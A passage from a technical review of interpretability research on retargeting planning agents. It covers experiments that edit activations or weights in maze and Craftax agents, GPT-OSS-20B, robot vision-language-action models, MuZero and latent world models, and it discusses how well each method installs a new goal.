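The Sokoban edits changed the network's next move and its routes, but after every successful edit the network still pushed the boxes onto their targets. Finding out whether an engineer can give the agent a different goal requires a harder test.

### From one move to a new objective

Researchers have edited planners in ways that look similar but require very different things of the agent. The least demanding test is to change the agent's next action, because an edit near the output can do this without changing the plan or the goal. The most demanding is to give the agent a new goal, because it must then use its search to pursue that goal.

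| Test | What the edited agent has to do | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change the next action | Make a different move | Whether it would follow a different plan to the end |
| Change the route | Reach the same goal another way | Whether its destination can change |
| Move the goal object | Go where the network now represents the object | Whether it could want anything else |
| Install a new objective | Pursue another outcome in every layout | Whether this works for goals it never learned |

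### The retargeting score

The retargeting score measures success at the last of these tests. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. With every return measured on the new goal, the score is

(return of edited agent − return of unedited agent) / (return of trained agent − return of unedited agent)

where the trained agent is one that learned the new goal by ordinary training. Suppose the new goal is to collect coal. If the unedited agent collects 2 pieces per episode, the trained agent 10 and the edited agent 8, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. An edit with no effect scores 0, and one that works as well as training scores 1. The score can exceed 1 if the training was short, so researchers should report how long it lasted.

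The score is unreliable when the unedited agent already does well on the new goal. If the unedited agent collects 9 pieces and the trained agent collects 10, an error of half a piece in the edited agent's return changes the score by 0.5. Goals on which the unedited agent does poorly are better choices.

But with such goals, breaking the agent can raise the score. Suppose an agent at the fork always goes to the red item, and the new goal gives a reward of 1 for blue and 0 for red. The unedited agent gets 0, and an agent trained on the new goal gets 1. If an edit scrambles the network so that the agent turns left or right at random, the agent gets 0.5 on average, and the edit scores 0.5.

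The score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how much the edit damages the agent's general competence. One way to measure this is to write in the agent's old goal with the same editing method, which should leave its return on that goal unchanged. The scrambled agent would reach red only half the time, losing half its old return. If the method cannot write in the old goal, researchers can instead measure skills that any goal requires, such as staying alive or avoiding walls.

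### Why reversing a goal is not enough

The merged network has no separate goal, but it can still get a perfect retargeting score of 1. Its single hidden unit holds *m* × *g*. Flipping the unit's sign gives *m* × (−*g*), which is what the network would compute with the opposite goal. An agent whose goal was red now goes to blue in both layouts. A second flip restores the old behaviour, so the edit does no damage.

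This works because there are only two items, and they are always on opposite sides. A network that has computed how to reach red has therefore also computed how to reach blue.

One remedy is to set a specific goal instead of reversing the current one. Suppose the agent's goal is red in half of the runs and blue in the other half, and the experimenter tries to make it reach blue every time. The unedited agent reaches blue in half of the runs. Setting the separate network's goal unit to −1 raises this to 100%, which gives a score of 1. Flipping the merged network's unit sends the agent to blue only when its original goal was red, so it still reaches blue in half of the runs and scores 0. Holding that unit at a fixed value also scores 0, because the agent then always turns the same way.

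The other remedy is to use at least three goals. For example, a red, a blue and a green item could appear in random order on the three branches of a fork. A merged network could store one number per branch, 1 for the branch with the goal item and 0 for the others. If the goal is red, flipping the signs gives −1 for the red branch and 0 for the other two, so the agent avoids red and chooses between blue and green at random, reaching blue half the time.

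No edit that uses only these three numbers can do better, because they determine which branch has red but not which of the other branches has blue. With *n* items, the limit is 1/(*n* − 1), or about 11% for ten items. A network with a separate goal variable can still reach 100%.

A trained network's goal may be hard to reverse. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" for their maze network by subtracting its activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with cheese. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the network to that corner, but subtracting it did not repel the network. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which is different from making the network want to avoid it.

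### Copying a goal's position into a language model

Arghal and colleagues copied activations between runs of the language model GPT-OSS-20B on pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They tested only the model's next action. They tried four places in the text: the whole grid, only the changed squares, and the points just before and just after the model's written reasoning. They copied three layers one at a time, and then all layers together.

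Copying a single layer never changed the action, but copying all layers at once always did. In another 144 runs, the right action was the same in both grids, and copying left it unchanged every time, so the copying itself did not damage the model's choice.

The single-layer failures are striking because a probe could read the goal's position from a single layer. A non-linear probe on layer 15 correctly labelled 83% to 99% of the goal squares, depending on grid size, although it often labelled neighbouring squares as goals too.

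Success when copying all layers is weak evidence for a separate goal variable. Copying every layer at the grid's position in the text is almost the same as giving the model the other grid. Copying every layer just before the action may only carry over the answer. The experiment also stopped after one action, so it could not show whether the agent would have continued to the new destination.

### A robot arm that follows the wrong path

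An edit can control an agent's whole path without changing its goal. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One of these models, π0.5, has a vision-language part that reads the images and the instruction, and an "action expert" that generates the movements.

The researchers recorded the action expert's activations while the model performed one task, then wrote them into two of its layers at every step of a different task in a different scene. The arm followed the path from the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes and completed the instructed task in only 2.6%. Random edits of the same size redirected the arm no more often than chance.

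They repeated this on a real robot arm with two tasks, placing a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. The arm switched to the recorded task in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, which is excellent by the usual standards of steering.

Then they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. With the edit, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and either picked up the wrong block or closed on empty air. Without the edit, it went to the object's new position. The copied activations therefore contained a path to fixed coordinates, not the goal of picking up an object.

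The results for other models show why damage needs to be measured separately. After the same kind of edit, SmolVLA's movements resembled the recorded task more than the instructed one in only 52.1% of the clear cases, close to chance. It also never completed the instructed task, so the edit had stopped the model from working without switching it to the recorded task.

Looking for the goal in the vision-language part worked better. When the researchers gave no instruction but edited that part's activations at the instruction's position, four of the five models again chose the right task. Random edits and edits from the wrong task did not have this effect.

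### Moving the cheese inside the network

The maze network passes a harder test, because edits to it can change where it goes without specifying the route. To measure how well this works, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and tried to send the network to every open square of a maze. For each square, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities the network assigned to the steps along the direct path. This is a kind of average per step, so near and distant squares can be compared.

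In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one activation in a single cheese-tracking channel gave a mean of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. Placing cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese somewhere outside those channels. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach, and some edits failed.

Comparing an edit with real cheese placed on the target square is a good way to judge the edit, because the real cheese shows how well the network can reach that square at all. But both methods rely on the network's existing attraction to cheese.

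### Changing one word in a robot's instruction

Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, came closer to setting a named goal. They also worked with π0.5, but edited activations in the vision-language part, and only those for the word that specified the goal. In two of their simulated scenes, the arm has to take one of two black bowls, from a stove or a wooden cabinet, and put it on a plate.

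They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at once. To redirect the arm, they set the features typical of "stove" to zero and wrote in those typical of "wooden cabinet". The instruction still named the stove, but the arm took the bowl from the cabinet in 20 of 20 runs. Swapping random features never made it do this in that scene. When the instruction named the cabinet, the unedited model also succeeded in 20 of 20 runs, so the edit worked as well as changing the instruction.

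With only two bowls, the sign-flip problem could arise, because an edit that merely suppressed "stove" might send the arm to the other bowl. Perales Valdes and Garg tested this by removing the old word's features without adding the new ones. In the five scenes where the full edit worked at least 16 times out of 20, removal alone redirected the arm at most once in 20 runs, so the new word's features were necessary.

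There was also little sign of general damage. Of the runs that failed to complete the new task, 89% completed the original one.

The results varied between scenes and methods. For the reverse change, from cabinet to stove, swapping 16 features per word worked in 8 of 20 runs, and swapping up to 64 in all 20. With another type of autoencoder, random edits redirected the arm in up to 17 of 20 runs, mostly because they were far larger than the real difference between the words. A random control is therefore useful only if its edits are similar in size to that difference.

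Even without the autoencoder, adding the average difference between the two words' activations redirected the arm in 5 to 9 of 10 runs, and doubling that difference raised this to 8 to 10.

The information that determines the goal also apparently spread from the goal word to the camera images by the middle layers. Copying activations for the goal word alone worked up to layer 6 when the word specified a location, but only up to layer 2 when it specified an object. Adding the activations for the rest of the instruction made little difference, but also adding those for the camera images made the edit work up to layer 13.

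This is the best evidence so far that an edit can select a goal in a large trained planner. But the most successful edits were made just after the input, where changing the word's activations is close to changing the word. Every new goal was also a task the model could already do when told, so the test shows that an edit can choose among learned goals but not that it can add one. A useful further test would be to move the bowls, as Grant and colleagues moved their objects, and check whether the edited arm still finds them.

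### Transplanting weights in Craftax

Bush, who also led the Sokoban probing study, tried retargeting directly in *Searching for Goals*, a post inspired by Wentworth's proposal. Bush considers retargeting infeasible in Sokoban and instead used Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps.

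The first attempt used linear probes to look for goals in the activations. The probes predicted several candidate goals accurately, but probes given only the raw observation did just as well. An agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what to do next, so a probe can predict a likely goal even if the network does not represent one. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors did not make it pursue other goals.

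The second attempt looked in the weights. Bush trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with different rewards, for example only for killing cows, and penalized large changes to the weights. Bush then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights made the original agent do as well on the new reward as the fully retrained copy, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

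Bush used the unedited agent's return as the baseline, as the retargeting score does, and by that measure these edits score about 1. But the method needs a retrained agent to make the edit, so it does not save the work that retargeting is supposed to save. A score of 1 also means only that the edited agent matches the retrained one, which may itself pursue the goal by simple means.

Bush thinks the transplanted weights are more likely to strengthen existing reflexes, such as attacking a cow when one is near, than to be part of an evaluation that the agent's search uses. Most of the new rewards were for things the agent had already learned to do because they helped in the ordinary game. An unfamiliar goal that required a long plan would better test whether the agent can use its search to pursue a new goal.

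### MuZero's search and its old habits

Some planners have separate components for prediction and evaluation by design. MuZero, which plays board games and Atari games at a very high level, learns a model that predicts the consequences of actions and then searches with it. The model learns to predict only rewards, values (estimates of future reward) and the moves that the search is likely to choose, not what the screen or board will look like.

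A learned policy also guides the search. At each position, MuZero explores the action *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* · π(*a*) · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to *a*)

Here *Q*(*a*) is the estimated value of action *a*, π(*a*) is the probability the policy gives it, and *c* sets the weight of the second term. When π(*a*) is low, the search explores the action little unless *Q*(*a*) is high.

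*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero's learned model in three environments: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout. The less likely MuZero was to choose an action sequence, the less accurately the model predicted its rewards. In the first two environments, models from early in training also evaluated the same agent's later, better policies inaccurately.

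He et al. then removed the policy's guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising, and estimated the value of positions by random play inside the model. In the pole-balancing task, the search worked to some extent but much worse than with a perfect model. In the other two environments, it failed completely. They concluded that the policy both saves time and keeps the search where the model is accurate.

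They did not change the rewards, but their results suggest what would happen if someone did. A new goal would often require actions that were rare under the old one, and the model predicts the effects of such actions badly. The old policy would steer the search back toward the old goal, but without it the search would run into more of the model's errors. Mark Xu's objection about Stockfish's heuristics also applies to the model's predictions, even though the components have separate names.

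### World models that can take any goal image

With a latent world model, the goal is even more clearly separate from the predictions. The model turns a camera image into a vector and predicts how each action will change that vector. The planner turns an image of the desired situation into a vector too, then searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to that vector. Any image can serve as the goal, and changing it doesn't affect the predictions.

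*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) studied such a planner in an environment with two rooms connected by a door. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Its predictions were still good at 75 steps, and a linear probe could read the agent's position from the vectors with an *R*² of 0.99.

The problem was the score. The distance between vectors rose with the real distance at first, levelled off at about 80 units, and began to fall beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could improve the score.

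Singh left the model as it was and replaced only the score. Using the distance between positions read by the probe raised success on the distant goals to 88%. Using an estimate of the number of steps between two images raised it to 98%. The step-based score predicted spatial distance less accurately, but it worked better because it accounted for the wall between the rooms. For another version of the model, whose predictions were less accurate, the position-based score worked better, with 70% success against 34% for the step-based score. The study used one environment and one training run for each model, so the exact figures may differ in other settings.

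In *Aim Short to Reach Far*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of failure in four tasks and proved that it can occur even when the predictions and the short search are perfect. In their example, an agent moves along the curve (*s*, *s*²) toward a goal at (2, 4). At (−1, 1), its squared distance from the goal is 3² + 3² = 18. To reach the goal, it has to pass through (0, 0), where the squared distance is 2² + 4² = 20. The agent looks only a few steps ahead, and every forward move within that range takes it farther from the goal, so staying still scores best and the agent never moves.

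They addressed this by aiming at a nearby point on a recorded route to the goal. With the same frozen model and search method, average success rose from 9.2% to 59.8%. More searching did not make up for a distant target, since two rounds of search toward a nearby target beat 30 rounds toward the final goal in every task.

These planners pass a test of separation by construction because they take the goal as an independent vector. They still fail with many new goals because the evaluation must also identify which intermediate steps make progress toward the goal. Both repairs left the predictions unchanged, so the separation made the fault easy to fix once it was found.

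*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) gives a more favourable example. Its agent learns a map of a maze that does not depend on rewards, then pursues a series of goals without further learning. The version that plans at two levels reached all 5 goals in a small maze, all 5 in a medium one and all 6 in a large one. The version that plans at one level reached 5, 2 and 0. Both versions have a map that is independent of the goal, but only the two-level version could use it over long distances.

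### What each measure predicts about retargeting

Each measure of separation gives a reason to expect a particular kind of edit to work, but none can replace trying a new goal. Each measure also has its own typical way of being wrong.

| Measure | What it predicts | What it leaves open | Result that would prove it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on familiar goals | Copying in another familiar goal will redirect the agent | Goals the agent never had, and values set by hand | Every familiar swap succeeds, but a new goal scores near 0 |
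| Low leakage | Changing the goal need not disturb the predictions | Whether the predictions cover what the new goal needs | The goal changes cleanly, but the agent plans badly for it |
| High usable information | A simple edit may be able to find the variable | Whether the planner uses the variable | A probe reads it almost perfectly, but rewriting it has no effect |
| Successful steering | The edited activations influence behaviour | Whether the edit set a goal, a place or a path | The object moves, but the agent goes to its old position |

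The heuristics model shows how IIA can mislead. If a planner has one rule for red and another for blue, every swap between those goals can succeed, giving an IIA of 100%, even though the planner has no rule to apply when an engineer changes the goal to green.

Leaving some goals out when fitting the alignment map is a useful precaution, just as Sutter and colleagues left out names. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) is somewhat encouraging because it argues that causal mechanisms inside a language model help predict whether its answers to unfamiliar inputs will be correct. But the network already had even the held-out goals in some run, so this precaution does not test goals that are new to the network.

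Leakage can be low even when search and evaluation are not separate. MuZero trained on a single game would have a leakage of 0 because its goal never varies, although its search depends heavily on habits learned for that game.

Low leakage in one layer is also weak evidence of low leakage in the next. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) studied networks whose inputs already separated the factors. Later layers usually mixed the factors again, and the networks handled new combinations by blending memorised examples. The equivalent test for a planner is to leave some combinations of goal and layout out of training and see whether the planner can handle them.

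The evidence on usable information is mixed. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) distinguishes three easily confused claims about robot models. The first is that a probe can read a variable on familiar inputs, the second is that the probe keeps working when someone deliberately changes the scene, and the third is that editing the model's activations along the probe's direction reproduces the effect of such a change. If a red mug was the only target in training, a probe for the target's position would support the first claim even if it always output the mug's position.

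*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied medical language models and found no correlation between a probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering in that case (*r* = −0.002). Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports steering that worked over 90% of the time with vectors that made no sense when read through the model's own output layer.

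However, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that readability through the output layer strongly predicts where steering works. These findings are compatible if readability helps to choose a promising concept and layer but cannot guarantee the result in a particular case. An engineer could reasonably use readability to decide where to try an edit first.

Steering is the closest of the four to retargeting, so it is the easiest to mistake for it. It can succeed without changing the goal, either through a parasite feature or by copying a path, as it did in the robot arm. The most useful check is to keep the edit fixed while changing the layout. If the edit really changed the goal, it should still work when the object moves, when another object takes its old place, and when the usual route is blocked.
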